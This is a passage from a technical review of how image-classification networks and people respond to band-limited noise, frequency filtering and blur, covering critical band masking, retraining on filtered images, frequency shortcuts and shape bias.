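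Subramanian and colleagues extended the method to photographs and gave the same test to 14 people and 76 neural networks. They converted 1,100 ImageNet pictures from 16 broad categories, such as dog, chair and truck, to grey at 20% contrast. They then added Gaussian noise in one of seven octave-wide bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, giving 29 conditions including the noiseless pictures.

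Participants took the test online, where they saw one picture at a time above 16 category buttons and had unlimited time to choose. After 50 practice trials with feedback, each person completed 1,050 trials without feedback, or about 36 per condition. The networks were standard pretrained models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, self-supervised models and adversarially trained ones. Each had learned ImageNet's 1,000 fine categories, so Subramanian and colleagues averaged a network's probabilities over the fine categories within each of the 16 broad ones and took the broad category with the highest average as its answer.

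The analysis finds, for each band, the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50%. It converts these thresholds to a sensitivity score from 0 (more than 0.16) to 4 (0.02), in which each step from 1 upwards means that half as much noise is enough. Numbering the bands $k = 0, \dots, 6$, it then fits a bell curve to the scores:

$$g(k) = A\,e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2s^2}.$$

The curve is the observer's channel. Its centre frequency is $1.75 \times 2^{\mu}$ cycles per image, its bandwidth (full width at half height) is $2s\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves, and its peak noise sensitivity is $2^{A-4}$.

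The human channel was 1.0 octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found channels about this narrow for letters and simple gratings, but the result surprised Subramanian and colleagues because photographs contain objects and features of many sizes. The networks' channels were wider, ranging from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer (ViT-B) to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. As a result, the networks failed when noise was added at frequencies below and above the human channel, where people hardly noticed it.

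### How firm the human figure is

The gap between people and networks looks reliable, but the exact human bandwidth looks less certain. In their supplement, Subramanian and colleagues give the parameters of the human curve as $A = 4.00$, $\mu = 4.50$ and $s = 0.42$. With these values, the curve is 2.0 at the 28-cycle and 56-cycle bands and practically zero at the other five. The fitted channel therefore represents a threshold of about 0.08 in those two neighbouring bands and no measurable threshold in the others. Its peak lies between the two bands, at an untested frequency, and its width depends on the shape of the curve that joins them.

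Averaging the data before fitting also changes the bandwidth estimate. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each person's data separately, the mean bandwidth was 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

*An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, re-analyses the data from the same 14 people. It defines bandwidth as the range over which the threshold noise power stays within a factor of two of its minimum. By this measure the human channel is 1.5 octaves wide, and the paper describes typical networks as using around four octaves. It also places the human channel close to 19 cycles per image, about an octave below the earlier estimate of 28 to 56. Numbering the bands from 1 in one analysis and from 0 in the other would produce a shift of this size, though differences in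 the fitting could also be responsible.

The supplement's parameters for the networks are harder to use. They give ViT-B a bandwidth of 3.5 octaves instead of 2.30. The coarse scoring probably also explains why ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and four other networks have fitted curves that are identical to two decimal places. A finer series of noise strengths would separate them.

### Channel width, shape bias and resistance to attack

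Subramanian and colleagues also asked whether a network's channel predicts its shape bias, another way in which networks differ from people. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when a picture pairs, say, a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Across the 76 networks, bandwidth, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity together accounted for 51% of the variance in shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29%, and networks with narrower channels tended to have more shape bias. People fit this trend, with the narrowest channel and a shape bias of 0.99.

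Subramanian and colleagues measured adversarial robustness as accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures under a PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.1. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties accounted for 66% of the variance in robustness. The networks that best resisted the attack had wider channels and higher peak sensitivity to noise, the opposite of what the comparison with people would suggest. These networks are all ResNet-50s and differ only in how strong the attack was during training, so Subramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training itself widens the channel.

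This fits poorly with their suggestion that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. The remaining networks give the suggestion some support, since those with narrower channels tended to be more accurate under attack. But most of them resisted attacks so poorly that the trend only describes small differences between them. Shao and colleagues later tested the idea directly and found that training networks towards the human channel did not make them more robust.

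The 66% figure is shaky. The series contains only ten networks, and with so few, three predictors unrelated to robustness would explain a third of the variance on average. The attack was also unusually strong. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more common limit of 4/255, the correlation with bandwidth among adversarially trained networks was no longer significant. They think the weaker attack failed to separate these networks because even mild adversarial training protected against it. That would be surprising, because on a 224-pixel colour image, an L-infinity limit of 4/255 permits perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 6.1, larger than any used to train these networks.

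It is unclear whether adversarial training makes a network vulnerable to noise in more bands. Yin and colleagues found the reverse at high frequencies, where their adversarially trained network was far more robust to noise than the ordinary one. The low contrast of the grey pictures may explain much of the conflict. A network that gets 80% of the noiseless pictures right must lose 30 points before it crosses the 50% threshold, while one that starts at 52% must lose only 2. Weak noise in almost any band will cause a 2-point drop, so the second network would seem to have a wide and very sensitive channel.

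Adversarially trained networks are the most likely to have this problem. The supplement lists the three most strongly adversarially trained ResNet-50s among 12 networks that scored below 50% on the low-contrast pictures before any noise was added. This is hard to reconcile with the main paper, which assigns one of the three a bandwidth of 5.98 octaves. Subramanian and colleagues also measured thresholds relative to each network's own noiseless accuracy, and the channels were very similar in the fraction of networks they checked. No one has done this for the whole adversarially trained series, so the widening could be partly a product of the threshold.

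The low contrast prevented nearly all clipping. Only two pictures had any clipped pixels, about 20 each, and only with the strongest, highest-frequency noise. Most networks that passed the 50% criterion were also about as accurate on the low-contrast grey pictures as on the originals. But reducing contrast to 20% makes a given noise five times stronger relative to the picture, so the threshold noise levels do not apply to ordinary photographs.

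### Band noise on vision transformers

Most of the networks above are convolutional: they process an image with small filters that slide across it. Vision transformers instead divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them through a mechanism called self-attention. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, tested a transformer and a ResNet with noise from narrow frequency windows. If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise and $M_f$ is a mask that keeps only the waves near frequency $f$, the noisy picture is

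$$x_{\text{noise}} = x_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta) \odot M_f\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The transformer was more vulnerable to low-frequency noise and the ResNet to high-frequency noise.

Park and Kim connect this to their finding that self-attention layers mostly reduced high-frequency signals, by averaging neighbouring features, while convolutions amplified them. This is good evidence that the two designs pass noise along differently. Park and Kim also infer that low frequencies are informative to self-attention and high frequencies to convolutions, and from this that transformers prefer shape and convolutional networks prefer texture. Added noise cannot establish either claim, because it measures how sensitive a network is to disturbance in a frequency band, not how much the network relies on that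 band to classify images.

The formula also does not rescale the noise to a fixed norm. With a square ring-shaped mask of constant width, the outermost ring contains 19% of all frequencies and a ring near the centre perhaps 3%, so the outer noise has about six times the energy. This affects comparisons between frequencies, but not comparisons between two networks at the same frequency.

Fewer studies have tested large pretrained models this way, and some use band noise for a different purpose. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) presents band-limited noise on a plain background as a pattern to detect. This measures the faintest pattern a model can detect, but gives little indication of how the same noise would affect object recognition. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) is closer to a masking test. It adds random band-limited noise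 to pictures from a set of multiple-choice questions and records how often a vision-language model changes its answer as the noise grows. It also tracks the margin between the original answer and the strongest alternative, which can reveal damage before any answers change.

### A network taught by an event camera

A band-noise test from September 2026 shows how much a large result can depend on the details. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) studied what a network learns from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up edges well but uniform surfaces hardly at all. They used a ResNet-34 trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. They then trained a second ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs, rewarding it partly for correct labels and partly for matching the first network's outputs, a method called distillation.

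The noise test followed Park and Kim's procedure with eleven frequency windows. In the highest window, centred at about 106 cycles per image, the event-distilled network lost 12.2 percentage points of accuracy and an ordinary ResNet-34 lost 29.6. The event-distilled network's advantage was concentrated above about 84 cycles per image. Below about 56, the two networks lost similar amounts of accuracy.

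Kihara and colleagues compared these results with those of the same network trained in other ways. The last column of the table below summarises accuracy under PGD attacks with L-infinity limits of up to 1/255; higher values are better.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Points lost in highest-frequency noise | PGD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 29.6 | 6.2 |
| Distilled from event camera | 69.7% | 12.2 | 8.9 |
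| Distilled from drawn edge maps | 71.1% | 35.5 | 7.5 |
| Distilled from imitation event data | 71.8% | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| Ordinary and stylised pictures | 72.2% | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4% | 16.2 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 1.5 | 24.1 |

Adversarial training did best in both tests and lost almost no accuracy in the noise. The two tests agreed less on the other networks, and using the noise test in place of PGD to save compute would have ranked several of them wrongly. Training on stylised pictures, which keep the shapes of objects but replace their textures, cut the accuracy lost to noise by two thirds but barely improved resistance to PGD. The network distilled from edge maps was more fragile than the ordinary one in high-frequency noise but slightly better under attack.

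The event-distilled network's advantage also did not extend to ordinary noise. On the Gaussian, shot and impulse noise in ImageNet-C, it did about as badly as the ordinary network or worse. This is unexpected, because most of the energy in white noise is at high frequencies. Kihara and colleagues attribute the result to white noise also reaching the low and middle frequencies, where the event-distilled network finds its edges. They support this with pictures of the noise and of an edge map split into bands, which show that the two overlap. They do not report accuracy with the low and middle frequencies removed from the noise, which would settle the question.

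The event-distilled network's advantage also depends on the training recipe. When both networks were trained with a longer and more modern recipe, the ordinary network lost 25.3 points in the highest band and the event-distilled one lost 21.1. The gap shrank from 17.4 points to 4.2, and the advantage under PGD disappeared.

Kihara and colleagues warn that their numbers can be compared only within one protocol. When they replaced the square ring in the frequency plane with a circular one and halved the noise amplitude, the measured losses shrank by roughly a factor of 100, although together these changes reduce the noise energy only about fivefold. When a network classifies most images by a wide margin, a modest change in noise strength can change accuracy a lot, and the weaker noise causes few errors. A statement like "this network loses 12 points at high frequencies" therefore means little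 without the protocol. Measuring thresholds, as critical band masking does, is better in this respect because it covers a range of noise strengths.

### Noise that acts outside its band

Critical band masking assumes that an observer passes the picture through a linear filter before any non-linear processing. Noise that the filter removes should not affect recognition, and the effect of the remaining noise should depend on how much gets through. According to Subramanian and colleagues, experiments on people support this. Adding noise in two separate bands raised the signal energy needed for recognition by nearly the sum of the increases each caused alone.

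A neural network need not work that way. Its non-linear steps can combine waves from two bands into waves at new frequencies. Transformers also repeatedly divide their internal signals by the overall spread of activity, so strong noise in one band can weaken their response to clean information in another. A loss of accuracy would then not show that the network uses the noisy band. Testing two bands separately and then together, as in the human experiments, would show how much the bands interact.

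Subramanian and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of ten people while they looked at band noise, either alone or on top of photographs. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responded strongly to noise across a range of about two octaves. In the ventral temporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects, the range was five octaves. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the photograph from the brain activity. The noise that disrupted this classifier stayed within about two octaves in every area, so the later area responded to noise at many frequencies that did not interfere with its information about the photograph. The same could be true of a network's internal layers, which is a reason to measure how noise affects the network's answers as well as its activations.

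### Masking and filtering compared

Even a perfect noise test would not show what happens when a band's information is missing. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work on letters by Majaj and colleagues for the difference between masking and filtering in people, and they leave it to future research. People can recognise CIFAR-10 pictures even though these contain no horizontal or vertical waves finer than 16 cycles per image, well below a channel of 28 to 56. This may be partly because the channel moves with the size of the picture: the most harmful noise frequency is constant neither in cycles per image nor in cycles per degree of the visual field. People may also use other frequencies when their preferred ones are absent, even though they do not switch when the preferred ones are merely noisy.

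*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* is the closest thing to a matched comparison of noise and filtering in current models. In two versions of a model called InternVL3, it found that noise did more damage than filtering when the average pixel change was equal across frequency bands and between the two kinds of test. It also measured how faint a pattern each model could detect at each frequency, by showing it band noise on a plain background and asking whether a pattern was there. Adding noise and filtering both reduced accuracy most near the frequencies where detection was best. The two models were chosen because their detection was clearly better at some intermediate frequencies, so the result may not hold for models without such a peak.

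## Experiments that blur images or filter out frequencies

A network's reliance on a frequency band sounds easy to measure: filter the band out of the test images and count the errors. But researchers run this experiment in two versions, and the results can differ enormously. In test-time filtering, a network learns from ordinary photographs and only the test images go through the filter. In train-and-test filtering, a new network learns from filtered images too. Let $A_0$ be the ordinary network's accuracy on unfiltered images, $A_{\text{test}}$ its accuracy on filtered ones, and $A_{\text{both}}$ the accuracy of the network that trains and tests on filtered images. Then

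$$A_0 - A_{\text{test}} = (A_0 - A_{\text{both}}) + (A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{test}}).$$

The first bracket on the right estimates how much the missing information matters. The second is the additional accuracy that the remaining frequencies could support but the ordinary network doesn't achieve. Filtering images at test time measures only the sum of the two.

### The same filters with and without retraining

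In the 2024 conference paper *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues ran both versions on ImageNet with MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network. Their filters had hard cutoffs.

| Cycles per image kept | Accuracy, filtered at test only | Accuracy, filtered in training too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 145 (nearly everything) | 73.2% | 73.2% |
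| 0 to 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 0 to 25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| 0 to 10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| 10 and above | 39.4% | 72.1% |
| 25 and above | 4.3% | 70.6% |
| 60 to 75 | 0.2% | 58.7% |

When only frequencies up to 25 cycles per image remain, the ordinary network loses 44 points. Retraining recovers 37 of them, so the missing information accounts for about 7. The right-hand column therefore shows that fine detail is mostly unnecessary for recognising these objects, although the middle column alone would suggest that it is essential.

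The frequencies are also highly redundant. A network can reach 66.5% accuracy using only frequencies below 25 cycles per image, and 70.6% using only those above 25. Zhang, Luo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 120 into eight bands, each 15 cycles wide, and each band alone was enough for an accuracy between 52% and 60%. The ordinary network reached 11% on the lowest band and at most 0.4% on any other.

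Yin and colleagues trained and tested models on severely filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% with a low-pass filter that made the pictures look like blobs of colour, whereas guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Accuracy exceeded 50% with a high-pass filter that left a residue almost invisible to people. They had to rescale each picture to unit variance to make the residue visible in print.

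This is good evidence that both ends of the spectrum contain information about the label and that a network can learn to use it. Yin and colleagues conclude from this that it is unsurprising for networks to use such fragile statistics. That conclusion needs separate evidence, because a network that can learn from filtered images when it has nothing else might learn something different from whole photographs. MobileNetV1's near-zero accuracy on isolated high-frequency bands doesn't settle whether it uses fine detail in whole photographs either, since it might use that detail only in combination with coarse layout.

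The almost invisible residue left after removing an image's low frequencies may still contain meaningful information. It is hard to see largely because its contrast is so low, and a network can amplify signals too faint for the eye to see. Sharp outlines contain high frequencies, so some of what remains may be ordinary shape information.

### Unfamiliar images, ringing and lost contrast

For the linear classifier described earlier, deleting a band only subtracts that band's contribution from the margin. A deep network, however, has learned to combine frequencies that always occurred together in training. An edge in a photograph usually has aligned low, middle and high frequencies, and removing some of them produces a kind of edge that was rare or absent in training. Later layers then receive unusual combinations of signals, and the network may fail to use evidence that is still in the image.

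The same problem affects Gaussian blur. Yin and colleagues' ordinary network fell from 96% accuracy to 73% on the blurred pictures in CIFAR-10-C. Another of their networks, trained with a built-in low-pass filter, had never used fine detail and fell only from 92% to 89%. The blurred pictures therefore contained enough information for 89% accuracy, and most of the ordinary network's loss came from its inability to use that information.

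The second bracket in the formula above can reflect more than unfamiliarity, though. A retrained network may also learn cues in the remaining band that the ordinary network never learned because it had easier ones. Either effect would produce a large gap between the two columns of the table, so retraining alone cannot distinguish between them.

Hard cutoffs also produce ripples, known as ringing. Next to a long straight edge, the brightness overshoots by about 9% of the step, and the ripples repeat roughly once per cycle of the cutoff frequency. On a 224-pixel image with a cutoff of 30 cycles per image, the ripples form faint stripes about 7.5 pixels apart, which a network may treat as texture. Clipping the pixel values after filtering puts back some of the frequencies that the filter removed. The discrete Fourier transform treats an image as if its left edge joined its right edge and its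 top joined its bottom, so filtering also produces ripples along the borders.

Gaussian blur doesn't cause ringing, because it averages neighbouring pixels using only positive weights. Repeating an experiment with a gradual filter that halves the amplitude at the original cutoff would therefore be an easy way to check whether ringing affected the result, although the gradual filter also lets through some frequencies that the hard cutoff removes.

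Filters also change contrast and brightness. In a photograph that follows the $1/f^2$ law, the waves above 28 cycles per image hold about 30% of the energy, so a high-pass filter at that frequency cuts the contrast to about 55% of the original. It also removes the average brightness. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' mildest high-pass filter, with a cutoff at 1 cycle per image, removed little besides the average brightness, yet it lowered the ordinary network's score by 3 points and the retrained network's by 0.1. A tester can restore the original average brightness and contrast after filtering, but this also amplifies whatever remains in the image.

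### Natural Jammers

Low-pass filtering can correct errors as well as cause them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, proposed that fine detail in some unmodified photographs misleads standard networks. They compared two versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and one trained adversarially with an L2 limit of 1. They sorted the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by which network classified them correctly, then tested the standard network on the same images after applying a low-pass filter with a hard circular cutoff.

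| Network that was right on the original | Images | Ordinary network, original | Ordinary network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 100% | 85.1% (cutoff 50) |
| Only the ordinary one | 5,002 | 100% | 23.7% (cutoff 30) |
| Only the adversarially trained one | 2,140 | 0% | 31.8% (cutoff 50) |
| Neither | 9,787 | 0% | – |

The experiment tested cutoffs from 10 to 112 cycles per image. *Natural Jammers* calls the 2,140 images the "jammed set" and argues that their high frequencies point to a wrong label, so removing those frequencies lets the ordinary network recover. On the 5,002 images that only the ordinary network got right, accuracy collapsed without the high frequencies, which had supposedly served as a fragile shortcut.

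The two headline numbers come from different cutoffs. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' MobileNetV1 kept 40% of its original accuracy at a cutoff of 25 and 73% at a cutoff of 45, so a cutoff of 30 would probably reduce any ordinary network's accuracy sharply on any set of images. Accuracy of 23.7% at that cutoff is still low, but it doesn't show that those predictions depended entirely on high-frequency shortcuts, which is how *Natural Jammers* interprets it. Another network had misclassified all of these images, so many of them may simply be difficult.

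The rise from 0% to 31.8% has a more serious problem. *Natural Jammers* acknowledges that accuracy on the jammed set is zero by construction, so any change to the images that alters some of the network's answers can only raise it. Selection could therefore produce some of the rise even if the high frequencies were not misleading.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how closely the ordinary network's margins before and after filtering are correlated. Of the 35,211 images that the adversarially trained network got right, the ordinary network got 33,071 (93.9%) right before filtering and 2,140 wrong. After filtering at a cutoff of 50, the ordinary network got 85.1% of the 33,071 and 31.8% of the 2,140 right, or 81.9% overall. The estimate assumes that filtering lowers its margins on these images by the same amount on average and otherwise only reshuffles them at random. Accuracy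 on the 2,140 would then rise to 81.9% if the margins before and after filtering were unrelated, and stay at zero if they were perfectly correlated. If the margins are normally distributed, a correlation of about 0.65 gives the observed 31.8%.

Selection could therefore produce the entire rise, but the published numbers don't give the actual correlation, so they don't show whether it did. *Natural Jammers* also contains evidence that the ordinary network's answers on these images change easily. Cropping 2% from the edges and resizing moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed set and 873 others in. An image leaves the set if the ordinary network becomes right or the adversarially trained one becomes wrong, so the crop corrected at most 738 of the ordinary network's errors, or 34%. This upper limit is close to the filter's 31.8%, although a small crop does not target high frequencies.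 The ordinary network also recovered on some images when Zhang and colleagues painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it.

*Natural Jammers* interprets this turnover as a "substitution paradox", in which individual jammers are fragile but their total number stays about the same. Two imperfect networks with somewhat independent errors would produce the same pattern, because a small change to the images would move some across each network's decision boundary in both directions and change the totals little. Which images are jammers also depends heavily on the networks. Jammed sets from two different architectures typically share less than 15% of their combined images.

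A better test would use one ordinary network to choose the images and a second, trained from a different random starting point, to measure the effect of filtering. The selection would not force the second network's accuracy to start at zero, so a rise after filtering would be much harder to attribute to selection. It would also help to compare the low-pass filter with a change that alters just as many answers but keeps the high frequencies.

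Whatever causes the recovery, filtering is a poor remedy. At a cutoff of 50, the ordinary network gets about 680 more images right in the jammed set, but it gets about 4,900 wrong that both networks originally got right.

### Moving high frequencies to another image

*Natural Jammers* also tested whether the supposedly misleading detail works on its own. Zhang and colleagues took the waves above 50 cycles per image from a jammed image and combined them with the lower waves of an image that both networks had classified correctly:

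$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M \odot \mathcal{F}(x_{\text{correct}}) + (1-M) \odot \mathcal{F}(x_{\text{jammed}})\big).$$

Here $M$ keeps the waves inside the cutoff. The ordinary network gave the hybrid the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairs. When a jammed image was reassembled from its own two parts, the network still gave it the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

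This fairly convincingly rules out the hypothesis that the high frequencies act like a universal adversarial pattern, which causes the same error on any picture. If they did, the wrong label should have transferred much more often. *Natural Jammers* draws the stronger conclusion that misleading detail must be "locked" to the spatial structure of its own image.

That conclusion needs a comparison with *helpful* high frequencies. If detail from a correctly classified dog also almost never makes the network classify a truck as a dog, the 0.17% would only be evidence that fine detail rarely outweighs another picture's coarse content, not that jammers are special. The low-frequency half of the hybrid is hard to outweigh, since the ordinary network recognises 85% of such images from that half alone. The reassembly test doesn't provide this comparison, because putting an image's own parts back together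 returns the original image.

### When low and high frequencies disagree

Zhang, Luo and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that when low and high frequencies conflict, the high ones usually determine the prediction. They gradually raised the cutoff of a low-pass filter and recorded the confidence of two networks, MobileNetV3-Large and the transformer Swin-T. Their example images came from six neighbouring ImageNet classes of spider. At low frequencies, both networks chose the same one of these classes for the images, and they moved to the correct species as finer detail returned.

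This may not be a conflict. Spiders of different species have similar coarse shapes, and a network that must choose one of 1,000 labels can't answer "some kind of spider" but has to name a particular one. If the low frequencies show only that the image contains a spider, the high frequencies add the missing distinction without contradicting them. The two would conflict only if the low frequencies favoured one label strongly enough to exclude the other.

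In their attack experiments, some attacked images were misclassified at full resolution, but low-pass-filtered copies of them still got the right label. The low frequencies in these images still supported the correct answer, but the disturbed high frequencies overrode them.

The spider and grafting results are compatible because the high frequencies need a larger effect to change the label in the grafting experiment. A spider's own fine detail lines up with its outline and only has to distinguish it from similar species. Grafted detail doesn't line up with anything in its new image and would have to move the label to an unrelated class. Swapping high frequencies between images of two spiders in the same position would show whether alignment or similarity of class matters more.

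### Frequency shortcuts for particular classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. A shortcut is an easy cue that happens to accompany a label in the training data, such as a photographer's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of horses. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for shortcuts that consist of a small set of frequencies. Their method works on one class at a time:

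1. Remove a single frequency from the test images of the class and record how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency and rank them by the rise.
3. Keep only the top 5% of frequencies, and filter the images of *all* classes in the same way.
4. Count how often the network gives the class's label to its own images and to other images.

On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras and 54% of container ships from 5% of their frequencies. Under the same filters, it recognised none of the wagons and 2% of the golden retrievers. It also labelled 12% of other images as zebras and 19% as container ships. With 50 test images per class, it labelled 27 container ships correctly and gave the same label to 85 images of other classes.

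Wang and colleagues (2023) treat a high rate of false positives as part of the evidence for a shortcut, because the retained frequencies alone seem to trigger the label. But a network may also assign a default label to strange images. One of their networks, trained with stylised pictures, recognised 98% of filtered Siamese cats but also labelled 55% of the other filtered images as Siamese cats. A default label cannot fully explain this result, because the network would then apply it to Siamese cats and other images at the same rate. Still, with so many false positives, the 98% greatly overstates how well the network can identify Siamese cats from those frequencies.

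The evidence that shortcuts depend on the data is stronger. Wang and colleagues made small synthetic images in four classes, one of which contained waves from only one frequency band. Networks learned this class first, whichever of the four bands it used. A vision transformer tested on photographs with the frequencies chosen for the stylised-picture ResNet recognised 92% of container ships, with 25% false positives. These networks seem to learn whichever band best separates the classes, rather than having a fixed preference for low or high frequencies.

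Their test of whether shortcuts harm generalisation is less convincing. It uses new drawings, paintings and toys of related objects, and counts a horse as correct only if the network labels it "zebra". ResNet-18 did this for 3% of horses, while its average accuracy across the ten classes was 37%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network has learned stripes and neglected the animal's shape. That may well be true, but a network that had learned both could also reasonably label a horse as something other than a zebra.

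Removing one frequency at a time misses cues that depend on several frequencies together. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced this step with a random search. The search divides the spectrum into large patches, tries many random selections of 60% of them, and keeps the selections that give the lowest loss for a class. It then repeats the process within these selections, using smaller and smaller patches. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain. On the ten-class subset, with 5% of the spectrum kept, the share of airliners recognised was 88% using the new search and 8% using the older method. For oxen, the shares were 90% and 2%. The search also made it practical to analyse all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which revealed shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers.

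The most extreme case was "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of window screens in full images and 94% in images with only the selected 5% of frequencies. Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the network relies mainly on these frequencies for this class. However, the search chose filters only by how much they lowered the loss on the class's own images, and the test for a shortcut counts only true positives. Keeping a sparse scatter of frequencies tends to produce repeating stripes and grids, so the filter might make any picture look like a window screen. Measuring the false-positive rate, as in the 2023 method, would distinguish the two explanations.

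Of the 1,000 classes, those with shortcuts had higher accuracy than the others under common corruptions and a one-step gradient attack with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, but lower accuracy on paintings, cartoons and toys. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts are mostly textures, which corruptions and small attacks leave largely intact but artists do not preserve. Classes with shortcuts were also easier on ordinary images, so at least some of their advantage under attack may come from already having larger margins.

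### People and networks on filtered images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including low-pass and high-pass filtered ones. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise to interrupt further processing, and the person then chose one of 16 categories. The study collected 85,120 responses in a controlled laboratory.

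The best networks matched or exceeded people on 12 of the 17 sets, including high-pass filtering. People remained more robust on the other five: low-pass filtering, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and images with conflicting shape and texture. Like the retraining results, the low-pass result indicates that these images contain more usable information than ordinary networks extract from them.

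Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether networks and people made errors on the *same* images. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on about 90.5% of images by chance, so raw agreement is nearly useless. Error consistency corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}, \qquad e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

where $o$ is the observed agreement and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means that the errors fall on exactly the same images. On the five sets where people did better, including low-pass filtering, the more accurate networks also had more human-like errors. On the other 12, they did not.

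*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses blur to make networks behave more like people. It reuses the human responses from this benchmark and blurs only the networks' copies of the images. Its main network is a large OpenCLIP model, a vision transformer trained on image-caption pairs.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
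|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unblurred | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, blur of $\sigma = 2.5$ pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| People, on average | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, held the previous record for error consistency. Some attributed this to its training to generate images. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes high frequencies. Shrinking OpenCLIP's images to that size and enlarging them again raised its error consistency to 0.35, so learning to generate images seems unnecessary for high error consistency.

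Blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which by itself makes a higher error consistency possible. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest achievable error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. But similar accuracy cannot be the only cause, because Imagen was almost exactly as accurate as people and reached only 0.31. A natural control would be blurring with noise, or some other change that lowers accuracy by the same 6 points.

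Their explanation is that the blur imitates human vision at short viewing times. People are less sensitive to fine stripes when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, and a Gaussian blur with $\sigma$ near 2.5 pixels fits the measured sensitivity best. Using the human sensitivity curve as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the blur. They also used an algorithm to learn a filter that maximised error consistency, and the result was a low-pass filter that scored 0.38. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the algorithm favoured smooth, sparse filters and fitted 12,544 parameters to fewer than 12,000 images, with no separate test set. If the explanation is right, a different filter should work best at longer viewing times, but people make too few errors at those times for a useful comparison.

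The best blur does not fit well with Subramanian and colleagues' first band-noise estimate of the human channel's centre, 40 cycles per image. On a 224-pixel image, $\sigma = 2.5$ halves the amplitude at 17 cycles per image and leaves only 2% at 40. The blur fits better with their later estimate of about 19, where 41% remains. The two methods need not agree on a single frequency, because participants in the noise experiment had unlimited time and looked at low-contrast grey pictures.

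## Whether accuracy under blur shows reliance on texture

The blur that made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like also raised its shape bias, as if it had removed texture and left shape. This is why people often treat blur as a test for texture. They infer that a network relied on texture if it fails on blurred pictures and on shape if it succeeds.

A drop in accuracy under blur shows reliance on texture only if blur removes the texture that the network uses but leaves the object's shape usable, and if the missing texture causes the drop. The retraining experiments above cast doubt on the last condition, because much of the loss under filtering came from networks failing to use information that was still in the images.

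### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did the most to popularise the idea that networks prefer texture, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks). They first tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had never trained on such pictures, so unfamiliarity could explain the result. They therefore built more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different answers.

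The study started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures. A texture could be a patch of elephant skin or, for man-made things, many copies of the object side by side. All four networks tested classified all of these pictures correctly. A style transfer algorithm then repainted the objects with textures from other categories, producing 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

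If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

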